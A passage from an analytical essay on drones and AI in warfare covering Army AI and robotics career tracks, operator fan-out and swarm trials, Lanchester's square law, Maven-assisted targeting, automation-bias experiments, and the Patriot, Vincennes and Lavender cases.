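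As a result, pilots now have to choose a target that stands out from its background, with no similar vehicle close by, and know what makes the tracker lose it, such as smoke. Learning when to distrust the module probably takes longer than learning to operate it, because the tracker may work well on a clear training range and fail in conditions the trainee has never seen.

Guidance modules help ordinary pilots more than the best ones, who already hit their targets fairly often. Commanders could give the modules to beginners and save expert pilots for attacks that the software handles badly. Work has hardly changed for crews who control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, because the pilot keeps a clear video feed and steers the drone all the way to the target.

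If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, no pilot took part in the attack. Planners and programmers would still have made a pilot's decisions, but before launch and without seeing the street.

### New specialists and units

An army can make drones and AI an extra duty for many soldiers or a profession for a few. The US Army has recently created professions, including the 49B, an officer who specialises in AI and machine learning. The Decoder's *US Army creates dedicated AI officer career track* reports that selection would begin in January 2026 and that the Army planned to finish retraining the first group by the end of the fiscal year in September. These officers receive graduate-level training and practise building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to USBE and Information Technology's *Army establishes 49B AI/ML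 career path*. Their work includes speeding up decisions in battle, improving supply and supporting robots.

The 390A robotics technician has a more hands-on job, which includes programming, building and repairing robots and drones, and advising commanders on how to use them. The Army inducted its first ten in October 2026, all warrant officers, a rank for technical experts. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) describes a 19-week course in which candidates build from scratch drones that can navigate without GPS or radio signals. Classes of ten, run one after another, would produce fewer than 30 technicians a year, so the Army will need larger or parallel classes to supply many units.

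Chief Warrant Officer 5 Jerry Brown, of the Army's special forces, said robotics had to be a separate job because members of a special forces team already have too much to master to take it on as "an additional hat." The Air Force is taking the opposite course with its fighter pilots, who will direct drones while also flying their own aircraft. Both services may be right, because building and repairing robots is different work from commanding them. But Brown's concern about overload applies at least as strongly to a pilot in combat.

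The Army's plans for autonomous systems now extend well beyond a few specialists. On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered staff to work out how to fit the systems into at least six kinds of unit: aviation, armour, artillery and missiles, supply, engineers and training. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he also ordered new positions in all applicable units for 390A technicians and for 15X specialists, the enlisted soldiers who work with tactical drones. He wants the Army to prioritise buying and fielding several types of machine by fiscal 2028, including supply boats, combat vehicles and systems that clear minefields.

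Telle's memo also created the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on paper, but did not name a leader, location or starting date. An Army spokesperson had no information on how the service would pay for the changes.

The Pentagon wants all the services to create similar careers. Vincent reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, in their 30 November memo, set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on robotics career fields and ratings (the Navy's word for enlisted occupations). After that order, each service would still have to write the job descriptions, find instructors and recruit people.

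A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with dedicated career fields, but only the Senate's version includes this provision, according to a summary in the National Law Review. According to the same summary, the president can create the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command without a new law, contrary to a common claim, and notify Congress within 60 days. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require legislation.

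### Replacing people or extending them

Some writers expect machines to replace combatants and others expect machines to extend what combatants do, but both can be describing the same change. If a CCA takes the place of the second fighter in a formation, one pilot loses a seat and the remaining pilot can cover more sky. If the Air Force buys the CCA in addition to both fighters, nobody loses a seat. Whether a CCA replaces a pilot therefore depends on purchasing plans as much as on the aircraft's abilities.

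A post by the Internet Governance Project argues from history that new technology extends soldiers' jobs. Roman legionaries carried about 45 kilograms, and American soldiers in full combat gear still do. According to the post, as equipment became lighter and more precise, armies gave each soldier more to do instead of a lighter load. When tanks replaced horses, the cavalryman's job grew to include supporting other kinds of troops. On this view, AI should mostly prepare soldiers for surprises, for example by generating many different training scenarios.

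Machines have replaced people in some military jobs. Soviet designers began fitting tanks with automatic loaders in the 1960s, which eliminated the loader's job and cut the crew from four to three. The Phalanx gun took over aiming and firing from sailors. The weight a soldier carries is also an odd measure of whether machines replace people, because it leaves out the soldiers an army no longer needs.

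There is now more evidence that machines can replace people. AI has beaten an expert in a simulated dogfight, and software has written better plans than staff working outside their specialities. Ukrainian commanders, who are short of soldiers, have a strong reason to want such replacements. But even the attack near Lyptsi that used no infantry needed people to steer the robots, though they did so out of danger.

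Herr argued in 2015 that people would still be essential in the wars of 2030. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited chess, where teams of people and computers could then beat powerful computers, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. He also expected robots to take longer to become cheaper than people because the Pentagon favored expensive technology, but Ukraine now builds attack drones for around $500.

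His best example, the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, still supports his argument. A helicopter crashed almost as soon as the team arrived. The team then had to protect themselves without killing unarmed women and children, deal with neighbours approaching the compound, and search it for computers and files. No public test of military AI has involved anything like this mix of tasks. Machines have replaced people most completely in jobs with one well-defined task, such as loading a tank's gun. The argument that machines will extend what people can do, rather than replace them, is strongest for jobs like the raiders', where the tasks change from minute to minute.

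### Missiles and pilot skill over Vietnam

In the 1960s American planners were confident that radar and guided missiles would destroy enemy aircraft from a distance, so fighters would rarely come close enough to dogfight and pilots' skill at it would stop mattering. Herr describes how the military largely stopped specialised training in air combat tactics and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun.

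Over Vietnam, opposing aircraft met at close range, partly because American crews often had to identify a target by eye before they could fire. During the first half of the air war, the US Navy and the US Air Force each lost one aircraft for every two it shot down, far worse than they had expected. The Air Force blamed its technology and spent money on better missiles and aircraft, while the Navy blamed its training and founded TOPGUN, a school where pilots practised realistic air combat. From 1970 to 1973, according to Herr, the Navy shot down more than 12 North Vietnamese aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force's ratio did not improve.

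This is good evidence that skill still mattered, but training may not explain the whole gap, because the services also flew in different areas with different missiles. Missiles did later come to dominate air combat, as the planners expected, but their mistake was to drop the training before the new weapons worked well enough to replace it. Armed forces that now automate flying or target recognition could make the same mistake, even if the machines eventually become as good as their makers hope.

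### Calling a machine a teammate

Human-machine teaming means dividing a mission between people and machines that adjust to each other. Ordinary tools, such as rifles, don't adjust to their users, but a drone could take on more of the search when the pilot is under attack and hand decisions back afterwards. Thinking in terms of a team gives designers a reason to study what information people and machines need to exchange, the problem that Cropsey and Atwood describe.

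Critics of the term "teaming" object that it makes people and machines sound like equals. The Internet Governance Project argues that it treats them as "symmetric entities" with complementary strengths, whereas people in war have always used technology to do more. The objection has some force against the Air Force's 2019 study, which called for machines that could act as a subordinate, a peer or even a supervisor, but less against the current CCA plans, in which the pilot gives the orders and a person decides when to shoot.

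There are other reasons to be careful with the word "teammate." Unlike a human teammate, a drone can't answer for a mistake and doesn't share the danger. The Air Force values CCAs partly because commanders can take greater risks with them than with crewed jets, which fits poorly with calling them teammates. The word may also encourage pilots to trust a drone as they would a colleague, whose competence they judge partly from conversation and shared training. A drone's fluent messages or smooth flying are weak evidence of how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation, so pilots should base their trust on its test record.

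### Lost skills

In the Vietnam case, an organisation stopped teaching a skill. Automation can also weaken the skills of people who stop practising them, and it can keep beginners from ever learning them. A soldier who trains for a day on a guidance module may never learn to fly the last 500 metres by hand. If Russian crews find a way to confuse the tracker, that soldier has no older method to fall back on.

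It is hard to tell how much skill armed forces are losing. Herr wrote that the US military rarely assessed how training affected performance, especially in realistic conditions. A force that does not measure this may not discover that it has lost a skill until the machine doing that work fails. The loss can also be worth accepting. Few armies regret that most soldiers can no longer ride a horse, and dropping an old skill leaves more time to train new ones.

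The skills worth keeping are those people will need when an enemy disables the machines. Herr thought that operating without modern technology might become the most important skill in a war between two advanced forces, since both would attack each other's networks. He gave navigation and air-traffic control as examples. The 390A course prepares technicians for the loss of GPS and radio, but it relies mainly on more automation, in the form of AI that can navigate without either, which helps only while the AI works.

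CCAs could create a further gap. Fighter pilots normally fly as wingmen before they lead a formation, and they learn to lead partly by watching someone else do it. If drones take over many of the wingmen's places, the Air Force may end up with too few people who have learned how to command them. To prevent that, it will need another way to give young pilots the experience they now get as wingmen, probably with much more time in simulators.

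## Force multiplication and how to measure it

Force multiplication means getting more military effect from the same number of people or the same money. The phrase covers at least three quantities: the effect each person produces, the number of machines each operator directs, and the cost a force imposes on its enemy for every dollar it spends.

Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Frontiers of Physically Intelligent Agents*, define force multiplication by effect per person: one warfighter (the US military's term for a service member who fights or directly supports fighting) does the task of many, so an operation needs fewer soldiers. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, start from the number of machines per operator. They write that a swarm lets a soldier control more than 150 machines instead of one, and that this may make missions more effective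 by "several orders of magnitude". Even if every machine were as useful as the first, 150 machines would increase the effect by only about two orders of magnitude. Extra machines often add much less, as when ten drones watch the same road.

The three measures can give different results for the same technology. Suppose a $500 FPV drone hits its target 15 percent of the time, and a $100 guidance module raises this to 45 percent. Each pilot flies as many attacks as before and gets three times as many hits, so effect per person triples. Machines per operator stays at one. The drone cost per hit falls by a factor of 2.5, from about $3,300 to about $1,300.

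### How many machines one operator can direct

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can direct without neglecting any of them. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

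fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone works alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 180/30 + 1 = 7, because the operator has time to deal with six others while it works. If jamming cuts the 180 seconds to 45, fan-out falls to 2.5, so the operator can look after two drones and will sometimes neglect a third. Jamming would probably also lengthen each interaction, because the operator has to work out where the drone is and what it was doing. At 60 seconds per interaction, fan-out falls to 1.75 and the operator can look after only one drone.

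More autonomy can help by letting a drone keep operating without its communications link. *GURU* (2026), a preprint on automating critical operations, says military drones usually have at least one operator per aircraft. It contrasts this with CODE, a DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

Seven is an upper limit because it leaves the operator no spare time. In practice, drones need help at irregular moments, and several may need it at once. If both durations vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that, on average, 1.3 of the seven drones will be waiting for attention at any moment. The delay does little harm when a drone is photographing a field, but it could lead to the loss of a drone circling near air defences.

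Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If that adds 15 seconds to each interaction, fan-out in the example drops from seven to five. The task can also limit the number of useful robots before the operator's attention does, because two targets don't need more than two robots, and robots in a crowded space block each other. A designer can raise neglect time without making a robot more useful by slowing it down, so that it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

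Fan-out also depends on the operator's trust. An operator who distrusts a robot will check it long before it needs help. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its version of the formula on activity time, which is how long the robot actually stays active. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues use neglect tolerance to find the largest team a person can manage, but their predictions of team performance assume independence. Drones that share a target or a narrow street would not meet that assumption.

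Operators can control far more than seven drones by commanding them in groups. If one 30-second order directs ten drones, each drone takes only three seconds of the operator's time, and the same formula gives 180/3 + 1 = 61. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a person could command eight to twelve robots, and they turned to group orders to exceed that. The method works only while the drones can sort out the details among themselves. Taranta and colleagues repeat an example in which two robots push a box from its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. In such jobs, the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

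### The OFFSET trials

DARPA tested group command with real robots in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which sent swarms of small drones and ground vehicles into mock towns on US military training grounds. Two industry teams took part in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Taranta and colleagues, from Northrop Grumman, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

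The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured how the job affected the commander. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. Most orders were prepared manoeuvres, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could choose which vehicles carried them out. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

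Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these into a workload score, with 60 or more out of 100 counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (3.1 percent) reached that level. (The published figure is 3.2 percent, apparently calculated by dividing by the normal scores alone.) During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, the share rose to 16.2 percent.

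The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the radio network was failing. Later in the same shift, the commander ran more than 100 simulated vehicles with a workload that stayed mostly normal. The faults therefore seem to have burdened the commander more than the number of vehicles did. The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to assign vehicles. It had been mixing real drones with simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff near the launch area. In the formula, each order then covered one drone instead of ten.

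The trials are good evidence that one trained person can start and redirect a large swarm, but weaker evidence about workload. Adams and colleagues measured only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system and worked on the project since 2017. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so they estimated the visual part of the workload using a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, although one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job.

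The count of 103 vehicles for the whole shift includes simulated ones. On the demonstration day the team had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them while the visitors watched. The robots identified enemies, civilians and bombs by reading printed tags, so they didn't have to recognize real targets. The network broke down repeatedly even though no enemy was trying to jam it.

In combat, a swarm's size would keep changing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones and asked them the colour of the one drone that vanished. Volunteers tended to report a higher workload when the swarm had just shrunk slightly than when it had already been that size in the previous clip. Sudden increases of eight drones or more made them less accurate. The effects were modest,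 and identifying a missing drone is only a small part of commanding a swarm. Still, losing a few drones may not lower an operator's perceived workload as much as the drone count alone would predict. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

### What numbers are worth in a fight

When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said that the United States needed "both quality and quantity", as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a way of weighing one against the other in 1914. Suppose that A units fight B units, and that each surviving unit destroys enemies at a steady rate, a for the first side and b for the second. The losses are then

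dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight. The first side wins if aA² is larger than bB². A force's strength is therefore the killing rate of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, which is why this is called Lanchester's square law. Doubling the killing rate doubles the force's strength, but doubling the number of units quadruples it, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more units.

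If 200 drones fight 100 identical ones to the end, Lanchester's square law predicts that about 173 of the 200 survive (√(200² − 100²)). The larger side loses about 27 drones and destroys 100.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, which is a strong argument for letting each operator direct more machines, even if each machine fights somewhat less well. Suppose ten operators go from one drone each to three. If the 30 drones each fight as well as before, the force is nine times as strong. If divided attention cuts each drone's killing rate to a third, the force is still three times as strong. The gain disappears only when the killing rate falls to a ninth.

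The square law holds only if every unit can reach any enemy, can tell which enemies are still alive and switches to a new target after each kill. In a narrow street, only the units in front can fire, so the others add little until they move up. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers. Attempts to fit the law to records of real battles have had mixed results, so it is more useful for reasoning about a fight than for predicting the outcome.

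Many of the drones in Ukraine don't meet another of its conditions, because they explode on their first attack and can't attack again. If each has a 20 percent chance of destroying a target and there are plenty of targets, 100 drones destroy about 20 and 200 destroy about 40, so doubling the number of drones only doubles the number of targets destroyed. The squared advantage applies to machines that survive their own attacks, such as armed jets and ground robots with guns.

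If a defence has only enough shots to stop 80 drones in one raid, 20 drones get through in an attack of 100, and 120 get through in an attack of 200. Doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by six, which gives an attacker good reason to save up drones and launch them together.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff. Taken at face value, this is a roughly hundredfold gain in effect per person.

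Probasco works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The corps had developed its version of the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers in these exercises find possible targets, identify them, rule out those that would be unlawful to strike, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. In the later stages, these units fire live rounds at practice targets.

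The study gives no source for the comparison. It probably came from the interviews, and many interviewees had built or used the system. It is also unclear what the comparison measures. The study refers to performance, while the centre's online summary, CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes "artillery firing efficiency" with nearly two thousand fewer soldiers. Both terms suggest how quickly targets pass through the process, and neither covers how often the cell chose the right ones. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, against an enemy who was hiding, whereas the small cell worked in exercises.

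The two staff figures may not cover the same jobs. The 2,000 appear to include people who supplied the cell with information, but the 20 leave out those who supply the software, which at least 21 companies had worked on. When changing weather made one of its algorithms less accurate, soldiers noticed and went back to the developers to improve it. If the small cell depended on another 180 people elsewhere, the gain would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Some of that gain would also come from two decades of improvements in satellites and networks, which would have helped a cell without AI.

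Even a tenfold gain would be very large, and the software plausibly saves a lot of labour. Without it, staff collect images, match weapons to targets and request permission by hand. Army leaders now want units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people share the work evenly, each has 72 seconds per decision. Labour savings do not show whether anyone can judge a target properly in that time.

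The system has since spread widely. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It infers a more recent figure of about 80,000 from a claim by Palantir, the system's main contractor, that the number doubles every six months. These counts are weak evidence of the effect per person, because an army could give the software to every staff officer without reducing the size of any staff.

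### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

From late 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down attack drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen, in some cases with missiles that cost about $2 million each. Press reports at the time estimated that the simplest drones cost roughly $2,000 and larger ones $20,000. A defender who uses one missile per drone therefore spends 100 to 1,000 times as much as the attacker, or twice that if the crew fires two missiles to be safe.

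The crews were still right to fire. A destroyer costs around $2 billion and carries some 300 people. If a drone has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 million of damage, stopping it is worth $2 million on average, before counting any lives. The price ratio shows how cheaply the attacker forced the expense, not that the defender made a mistake. A country with a much larger budget can sustain this spending for some time, but its missiles may run out before its money does, because a destroyer has only about 90 launch tubes and normally reloads them in port.

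A cheaper interceptor can shift the cost advantage to the defender. The average cost of stopping one drone is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of success. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender spends $6,000 to destroy a $20,000 drone. If the attacker then builds a faster drone and the success rate drops to 10 percent, the cost per kill rises to $30,000. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 creates this problem for Ukraine's interceptors, although a jet engine also makes the drone more expensive.

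### The people behind an unmanned machine

Counting only operators leaves out most of the people who keep machines in action, such as the analysts and mechanics behind each American drone mission. The OFFSET swarms also needed many helpers, even though their robots were small and simple. Taranta and colleagues divided their team's work into five roles. A commander planned the mission, an operator gave the swarm its orders, an engineer watched the network and each robot's condition, and a field officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired the vehicles.

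On the other team, people changed batteries and stood in the town as safety spotters. Someone else told the commander in the headset which manoeuvres to order, so the commander did not make all the decisions alone.

Changing batteries alone can occupy several people. The drones in that swarm flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. Keeping 100 of them in the air at 15 minutes each requires 400 battery changes an hour. If each change takes one person a minute, the job takes nearly seven people working full time.

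Once support staff outnumber operators, raising fan-out further achieves very little. Suppose a swarm of 100 robots needs one commander and 19 other people, which makes five robots per person. Replacing the commander with flawless software would raise this only to about 5.3. Halving the support staff would free far more people, so automatic battery changes might add more to force multiplication than a better swarm interface. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to decline as the technology matures. That seems likely for charging and routine checks, but less so for repairing damaged robots or fitting them with explosives.

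In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) warn that a military with fewer operators may not be smaller overall, because repair and supply could create jobs that are hard to automate and grow with the number of machines. They compare this with the arrival of tanks, which reduced the infantry's share of armies without making infantry unnecessary.

Hidden labour also makes it hard to calculate effect per person from battlefield results. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. But to compare a drone soldier with an artillery soldier, an analyst would also have to count the people who find the targets and those who build, prepare and repair the drones.

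### Where the bottleneck moves

A sequence of tasks can go only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose a brigade's reconnaissance can find 30 targets an hour, its staff can approve 10, and its guns and drones can strike 20. If software raises approvals to 100 an hour, the brigade can strike 20 targets an hour, twice as many as before, even though approval became ten times as fast. Speeding up approval further would not increase strikes. More ammunition and drones could raise strikes to 30 an hour, at which point reconnaissance would become the limit.

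Time savings similarly shrink when measured over the whole planning process. Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If that step takes 20 minutes of a two-hour process, eliminating it shortens the process by a sixth.

Faster targeting increases the demand for reliable information and for shells, fuel and batteries, much of which reach the front by road. An army that uses up its supplies sooner gains speed for only a few days, which may be enough for a short battle but not for a war lasting years.

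### Enemies who multiply their force

Force multiplication helps a side win a war only if it exceeds the enemy's. Kaushal and colleagues expect the West to have no obvious, lasting lead in AI and autonomy over its main competitors. If both sides triple their numbers, Lanchester's equations predict that the same side will win in the same amount of time, with three times as many machines destroyed.

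An enemy can also attack the operators who make force multiplication possible. When a few operators direct many machines, each becomes a more valuable target, and Kaushal and colleagues expect opponents who can't reach them on the battlefield to look for them elsewhere. They cite the Iraqi missile that struck an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

Jamming can do similar damage without killing anyone. Ten operators with a fan-out of 7 direct 70 drones. If jamming cuts the fan-out to 2.5, they direct 25, and where the square law applies, the force loses almost seven eighths of its strength.

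## How well people supervise capable machines

Commanding more machines is dangerous if nobody notices their mistakes. Most military plans for AI rely on a person to catch these mistakes, either by approving each recommendation or by watching and stepping in. Psychologists have studied this kind of work for decades, mainly in aviation and process control, and have found that people are often bad at it.

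### Too much trust and too little attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when its record justifies trust.

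People who only monitor a machine also lose some situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A pilot flying by hand constantly feels and sees how the aircraft responds, while a supervisor watching an autopilot gets much less of this information and has less reason to think about it. If the machine then fails, the supervisor is slow to notice and has to work out what is going on before taking over. Psychologists call such a person "out of the loop", even if that person still has the formal power to approve or stop every attack.

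### Why reliability makes supervision harder

The more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and be able to take over when they have to. Endsley (2018) calls this the automation conundrum in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*.

Her figures for Google's self-driving cars help show why. In 2015 the cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements, when the software hands over control or the test driver takes it. By 2017 they drove 5,596 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a driver would have waited about 41 hours for a disengagement in 2015 and 187 hours, or more than four working weeks, in 2017. As the cars improved, the driver had to stay alert for much longer between disengagements.

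Experiments with decision aids support the same conclusion. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who sometimes see an aid make obvious mistakes are reminded to check it.

Endsley's conundrum is a general pattern drawn from many studies. A reliable system makes fewer mistakes for its supervisor to miss, so the pattern does not mean that reliable systems are more dangerous overall.

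### How errors grow with volume

If a system makes N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong and a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get through is

N × e × (1 − c)

The figures below are illustrative. The second system is five times as accurate as the first, but its reviewer has grown used to agreeing with it and catches far fewer of its errors.

| Recommendations | Share wrong | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
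|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20% | 160 |

At the same volume, the better system is clearly safer despite its inattentive reviewer. Above 2,500 recommendations, however, more errors get past its reviewer than the 40 that got past the worse system's reviewer at 1,000 (2,500 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 40). At 10,000 recommendations, 160 errors get through, four times as many. To reduce that to 40, the reviewer would have to catch 80 percent of the errors, a higher share than the worse system's reviewer caught.

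The last row is probably too optimistic. A reviewer who has to check ten times as many recommendations in the same number of hours has a tenth of the time for each, and the share of errors caught would probably fall below 20 percent. A higher fan-out has the same effect, because the operator has less attention for each machine.

An army might still accept 160 errors if the 9,840 other recommendations did a great deal of good. But it can't tell the public only that the new system is five times as accurate, because the number of people harmed depends on all three quantities in the formula.

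### How performance changes with the degree of automation

Researchers combined the results of 18 earlier experiments in a meta-analysis to test part of Endsley's conundrum. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as software that only diagnoses a fault and software that also recommends a response. The researchers ranked the conditions and measured how closely the rankings matched, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

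More automation was correlated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). More automation also tended to reduce situation awareness, though less consistently: five of 11 studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the loss occurs because people stop monitoring the process that the automation supports, so they do not notice when it fails.

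The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure rests on very few studies because some of the six did not measure that performance. If the pattern holds for targeting, a program that displays everything known about a building would be easier to supervise than one that recommends striking it.

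The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and many of the tasks were simple. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in real settings. Experienced crews may learn habits that keep them alert, but they also face boredom, fatigue and fear, which a short laboratory session leaves out.

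### The nine-country aircraft experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults on a task closer to military work, with 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

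In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

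The curve is good evidence that background affects how often people follow AI, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong to do so, because it treats a changed answer the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart may be sensible to take advice from a system that has passed extensive tests.

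### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

Civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 percent. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent, or about one round in 12, for cadets, after adjusting for differences in practice scores, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

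Kahn and colleagues also report that civilians and cadets rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 and 44.4 percent of rounds respectively. This comparison looks unreliable. The totals behind it match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include cases where people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent, so such cases would make up a much larger share of the cadets' supposed rejections.

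The study suggests that training can help, but it cannot show that training made the difference. The cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways, volunteered for the study, and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also worked at a screen with no lives at stake. The study could detect only errors of commission, because it did not test whether participants would miss something the AI had failed to mention.

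### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

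Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also blame human mistakes and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew therefore believed a missile was coming straight at them, and had roughly a minute to decide whether to fire.

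It is less clear how much of this was automation bias. The Tornado did not identify itself electronically as friendly, and investigators could not be certain why. With no such signal, little time and few other sources of information, even a sceptical crew might have fired. The people who set the rules, wrote the classification criteria and trained the crews had much more time to consider what would happen if the software made a mistake.

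Distrusting a system can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Telling crews to trust their machines less would therefore not have prevented both kinds of accident.

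### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the military knew from a sample that the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths.

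The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Both sides agree that analysts used Lavender but disagree about what it produced and how carefully people checked the results. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. But they say so in a footnote that relies on a single Washington Post article, which is not enough to overturn the officers' testimony. Records of how long each review took, and how often reviewers rejected a name, could settle much of the dispute,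 but the Israeli military has not published them.

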